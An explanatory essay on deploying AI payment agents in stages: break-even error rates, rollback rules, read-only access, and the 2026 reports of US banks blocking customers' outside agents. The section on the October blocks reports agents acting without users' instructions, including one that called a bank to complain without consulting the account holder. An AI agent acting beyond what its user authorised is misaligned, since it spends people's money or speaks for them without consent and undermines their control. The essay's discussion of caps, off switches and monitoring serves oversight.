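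Once the agent can send payments with approval, the company can see what happens after a payment request goes to the bank. Suppose the bank's confirmation arrives late, the software reports a failure, and the agent submits the payment again. Testing on old invoices would not have exposed this fault. A clerk who sees the same request twice in ten minutes might approve both.

Suppose the clerks review 5,000 payments of up to 1,000 euros to approved suppliers. They reject 18 as wrong and catch 90% of the planted errors, so the agent probably made about 20 errors in all. Is that good enough to let it make such payments alone? If the company again fails to recover 40% of the money, one error loses at most 400 euros:

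```
break-even error rate = 3 / 400 = 0.75%
```

If the agent makes 27 errors or fewer in 5,000 payments, and the errors are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.75%. The agent, with an error rate of about 0.4%, passes because the low cap limits the loss from each error. The same rate would be too high if each error lost 1,600 euros.

After this promotion, no clerk sees a payment before it goes out, so the company stops learning about errors unless it looks for them. It should check all of the agent's payments afterwards, at least at first. At 400 payments a month and two minutes each, this takes about 13 hours a month.

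The company should widen an agent's autonomy one change at a time. If it raises the cap, admits new suppliers and lengthens the time between checks in the same week, and errors then increase, it won't know which change was responsible. Some agents should never be given wider autonomy. With a cap of 10,000 euros, the break-even rate falls to 0.075%, which this agent doesn't come close to meeting, so it can keep paying small invoices for years and still not be fit to pay large ones.

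### Moving the agent back

The company should decide in advance when it will take away the agent's permissions, because a manager who depends on the agent will find reasons to keep it running. At 400 payments a month and an error rate of 0.5%, the agent will make an average of two errors a month. If the company moves the agent back to an earlier stage after three errors in a month, it will do so by chance in about one month out of three. If the threshold is six, this will happen by chance about once in five years. An agent whose error rate has risen to 2% will still have about an 81% chance of reaching six errors in the first month.

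Some events should move the agent back to an earlier stage whatever the count. One is a payment to an account that isn't on the payee list, which means both the model and the fixed code have failed. A new model, new instructions or a new accounting system should also move the agent back, because it makes the earlier evidence less relevant.

When a problem occurs, the agent only has to return to a stage that can expose it, which may not be the first. If late bank confirmations cause duplicate payments, the agent should return to the approval stage, because testing on old invoices would not reproduce the problem. A new model should first rerun the past cases. In every case, the company has to remove the payment tool, not just tell the agent to stop paying.

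### Where firms have placed their agents

Banks began with narrow permissions. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, describes two kinds of agent at the US bank BNY. One validated payment instructions, and the other found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to fix them, and submitted the code to a human manager for approval. Neither had broad access to company information. JPMorgan Chase was still considering how much access to give its own agents and planned to decide case by case.

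An agent that only validates instructions can let a wrong payment through or hold up a correct one, but it presumably can't start a payment. Its work is a good source of evidence because the bank can compare the agent's verdicts with those of existing checks.

By July 2026 the Singaporean bank DBS had connected roughly 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos for large corporate loans, according to *The 80 agent chain behind one loan*, an ai4fis newsletter article that draws on Computer Weekly and DBS. A relationship manager used to spend days reading reports and financial statements for each memo. Now the agents collect the material and draft the memo. In this section's terms, DBS has reached the drafting step, for decisions that involve much more money than an invoice. DBS checks the work between stages. These checks are necessary because if 75 agents each did their part correctly 99% of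 the time and nobody corrected the mistakes, fewer than half of the memos would be free of error.

Deployment has gone further for purchases. ai4fis reports that in the same month, more than 30 European banks, including HSBC UK and NatWest, let agents act with approval, buying from online shops once the customer confirms each purchase by passkey. In the US, Cross River and Stripe instead gave the agent a card number that works for a single purchase, so an agent that repeats an error at least can't reuse the card.

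Robinhood, the US brokerage, has reached the stage of letting agents act with customers' money. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, its accounts for agents have set limits and an off switch, and they keep the money separate from the customer's other funds. The customer bears the risk. This arrangement limits the loss a bad agent can cause, but it doesn't show how well an agent performs.

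Other figures are weaker evidence of readiness. ai4fis' *The joy of liability* (2026) reports that Fiserv, Chime and two credit unions announced automation rates of 63% to 70% in May 2026, across call centres, member service and credit decisions. An automation rate measures how much work an agent finishes without a person, not whether the work is correct. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* cites a KPMG survey which found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, but a pilot can involve anything from taking meeting notes to transferring money.

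### October 2026: banks shut out customers' agents

In these deployments, a bank or broker decided what the agent could do. During 2026, customers began deciding for themselves by giving their passwords to personal agents. Banks responded in October by restricting that access.

In September Meta launched Muse, an agent that sends emails, books travel and can read a user's financial accounts through Plaid, a company that passes account data to other firms. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let just any outside agent in. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). A JPMorgan spokesperson told Fortune that the bank blocks outside agents that log in with customers' credentials (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*).

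Dimon also said that JPMorgan uses agents internally and is "not against agents or for agents", according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026).

Other firms announced restrictions in the same week. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the brokerage was blocking unauthorised agents and put attempts by the major ones at ten to twenty a week. Citigroup said outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America also limited agents' access. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a person authorises money leaving an account, according to International Business Times' *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

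Wells Fargo chose new terms instead of a block. National Law Review counts four outright blocks in its text, but its table lists only three, at JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup.

On 22 October, Axios reported that banks were detecting outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to act independently of their users. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said that most of the agents were following their users' instructions but did not have the bank's permission. She also described an agent that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

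An agent can act without the bank's authorisation or without the customer's, and much of the coverage confused the two by calling all of these agents "unauthorised". If a customer tells an agent to pay the electricity bill and it does, the bank may not have authorised the login, but the agent hasn't made an error, because the customer wanted the payment. If the agent pays a bill that the customer meant to dispute, it has made an error, because the customer didn't authorise the payment, whatever the bank's terms say about passwords.

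The evidence also varies in strength. International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* separates what Axios reported from what Reuters confirmed. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting on the banks' contacts with regulators.

| Claim | Source of the claim |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab block outside agents that log in as customers | The firms' executives or spokespeople |
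| Bank of America limits agents' access | Its chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents | Unnamed sources |
| Some agents contacted call centres or acted without instructions | Unnamed sources cited by Axios |
| Bank executives have raised the issue with the Federal Reserve | An unnamed source; the Federal Reserve declined to comment |

Axios gave no number of affected accounts, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that no report confirmed that a customer had lost money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. The reports show that customers' agents were logging in and that banks were stopping them, but they are weak evidence of how often agents disobeyed their users.

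David Sacks, an investor whom CBS News calls the White House AI czar, objected to the alarm. He wrote on X that most of the activity seemed to come from customers who had shared their passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support such agents, and pointed to American Express, which users can connect to Muse and disconnect. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the rest of his post, where he called read-only permission "a sensible interim step" and said full access through a customer's password needs more care.

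The published evidence supports Sacks on cyberattacks, but an agent can send rent to the wrong landlord without attacking anyone. He also concedes in his post most of what the banks did in October, since they too allowed account reading and stopped outside agents from moving money. He and the banks mainly disagree about how soon the next step should follow.

### Why read-only access became the middle step

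Staged deployment is impossible when a customer shares their password with an agent, because the agent gets all of the customer's permissions at once. National Law Review notes that the bank's systems can't tell the agent apart from the customer, set separate limits for it or keep a separate record of what it did. The customer can tell the agent to only read the account, but nothing enforces that instruction.

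A dedicated connection lets the bank enforce a read-only limit. JPMorgan lets outside tools read balances through Plaid and similar services, but not send money or pay bills. Schwab is building its own connection with the Model Context Protocol. The protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so this depends on the permissions Schwab sets. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that the trial began with a single AI model, and that Schwab planned to add more clients and models over the following months. Schwab is thus expanding access to the trial before it lets the agents do more.

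Morgan Stanley has made a similar distinction. It reportedly blocks customers' personal agents, but Private Banker International reports that it is set to let the agents of thousands of corporate clients pull data from its stock-plan platforms. AI companies have moved in the same direction. Google's Gemini gained a read-only feature for analysing spending, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, TechRadar reports.

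Consumers also seem to hesitate at about the point where an agent can move money. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, half of Americans said they had made a purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

### The banks' interest in keeping deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to stop agents from moving money. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the difference is $320 to $490 a year. An agent could move the money overnight for a customer who might never get round to it.

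Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Sløk, warned in September of an "agentic bank run" in which software drains the cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans. According to Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly. This underestimates how much people dislike the chore, which an agent removes. But Wells Fargo's policy is consistent with his view, since the bank chose not to block agents outright.

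JPMorgan's conduct fits the commercial explanation better. While outside agents can only read accounts, the bank has begun piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for forecasting a customer's cash flow and moving money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). JPMorgan had also fought with Plaid in 2025 over access to customers' data, and PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reports that the dispute ended with an agreement to pay for that access.

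None of this refutes the safety argument. JPMorgan can test, limit and switch off Smart Cash, but not a stranger's agent that has a customer's password. Bank of America's demand for human approval would also do little to protect its deposits, because a customer offered 4% will probably approve the transfer.

If a bank next lets outside agents pay bills under a cap but still forbids transfers to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, safety will be a poor explanation, since transfers between one person's accounts are among the easiest to reverse. Federal rules may also affect what banks allow. The US consumer finance regulator is reconsidering its rule on customers' data, including whether banks may charge for access, and National Law Review expects banks to be more willing to admit agents if they can charge.

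### Does success at small tasks carry over to large ones?

Staged deployment assumes that an agent's record at one stage is evidence of how it will behave at the next. Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat defends this view in ABC Money by comparing agents with embedded finance, meaning financial services built into other companies' products. Access there started narrow, firms earned trust step by step, and within a few years the technology was ordinary infrastructure. But most embedded finance software follows fixed rules, so its past behaviour is a better guide to its future behaviour than an LLM's is.

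An agent that misreads amounts in summaries will misread them in payments too. A good record on summaries is weaker evidence than a poor one, because payments also require abilities that summaries don't test. For example, if 60 of 100 candidate agents misread invoices, another 10 read well but submit duplicate payments when the bank is slow, and 30 are sound, a trial on summaries removes only the 60. The trial is worthwhile because it raises the share of sound agents from 30% to 75%, but one in four of the remaining agents will still pay some invoices twice.

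The difference between tasks can also hide inside a single step. Suppose the agent has worked alone with approved suppliers and got 0.1% of payments wrong. The company then admits new suppliers, who send 5% of the invoices, and the agent gets 4% of those wrong because it has no stored details to compare. The overall rate almost triples:

```
95% x 0.1% + 5% x 4% = 0.295%
```

Large invoices may differ from small ones in the same way. They more often involve several deliveries, part-payments or a foreign currency, so thousands of correct payments for printer paper are weak evidence that the agent will correctly pay the final instalment on a machine.

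A trial can also miss rare errors. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 payments has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a trial of 5,000. At 10,000 payments a month, the company should then expect the fault about once every ten months, and may have raised the caps before it first occurs. If the fault does appear during the trial, it costs at most 400 euros, so staff may dismiss it as minor. It is better to estimate what each error could cost under the next step's limits. If the agent sends 900 euros to the wrong supplier, the company should ask whether anything except the cap would have stopped it from sending 90,000.

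A model update weakens the inference further, because the old model produced the record. If moving from past cases to working alone takes six months and the provider replaces the model every four, an agent that starts again after each update will never work alone. The company therefore needs a shorter process for updates. It could keep every invoice the agent has ever got wrong, test the new model on those first, and then run it beside the clerks for a week, which gives about 2,300 fresh invoices. This is enough to detect a change in common errors but not in rare ones, so the company should also lower the caps again.

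### The cost of waiting

If the agent is sound, each extra month of testing costs the company the 30,000 euros of clerks' time that the agent would save. If the clerks make more mistakes than the agent, the delay also means more wrong payments.

Suppose the agent may have a hidden fault, and that one more month of testing would reveal it. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of the fault multiplied by its cost exceeds the month's savings:

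```
fault would lose 80,000 euros:       wait if its chance is above  30,000 / 80,000     = 37.5%
fault would lose 2 million euros:    wait if its chance is above  30,000 / 2,000,000  =  1.5%
```

A company that is fairly sure of its agent should let it make ordinary payments, but even a small doubt justifies waiting another month before letting it make very large ones.

Some faults appear only in live use. A supplier may notice that nobody questions its invoices any more and become careless with them. Clerks may approve payments more hastily in the week before a holiday. The bank's fraud filter may react to payments made at 3 a.m. Testing on old invoices will not show any of this. A speaker quoted in American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue* said that banks don't want to be so averse to risk that they make no progress, but have to watch the agents "like hawks".

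Small caps make such learning affordable. An agent that makes 400 payments a month on its own, with a cap of 1,000 euros and an error rate of 0.5%, will lose at most about 800 euros in an average month and save 1,200. The company therefore comes out at least about 400 euros ahead while it gathers live evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the banks that stopped at read-only access. A bank could let outside agents pay existing billers up to 50 dollars at a time, with the customer's approval, and learn from the results. Letting agents read balances will never show how they handle payments. JPMorgan has set no timetable for allowing agents to act directly in its customers' accounts, so its customers can't yet tell whether read-only access will lead to payments.
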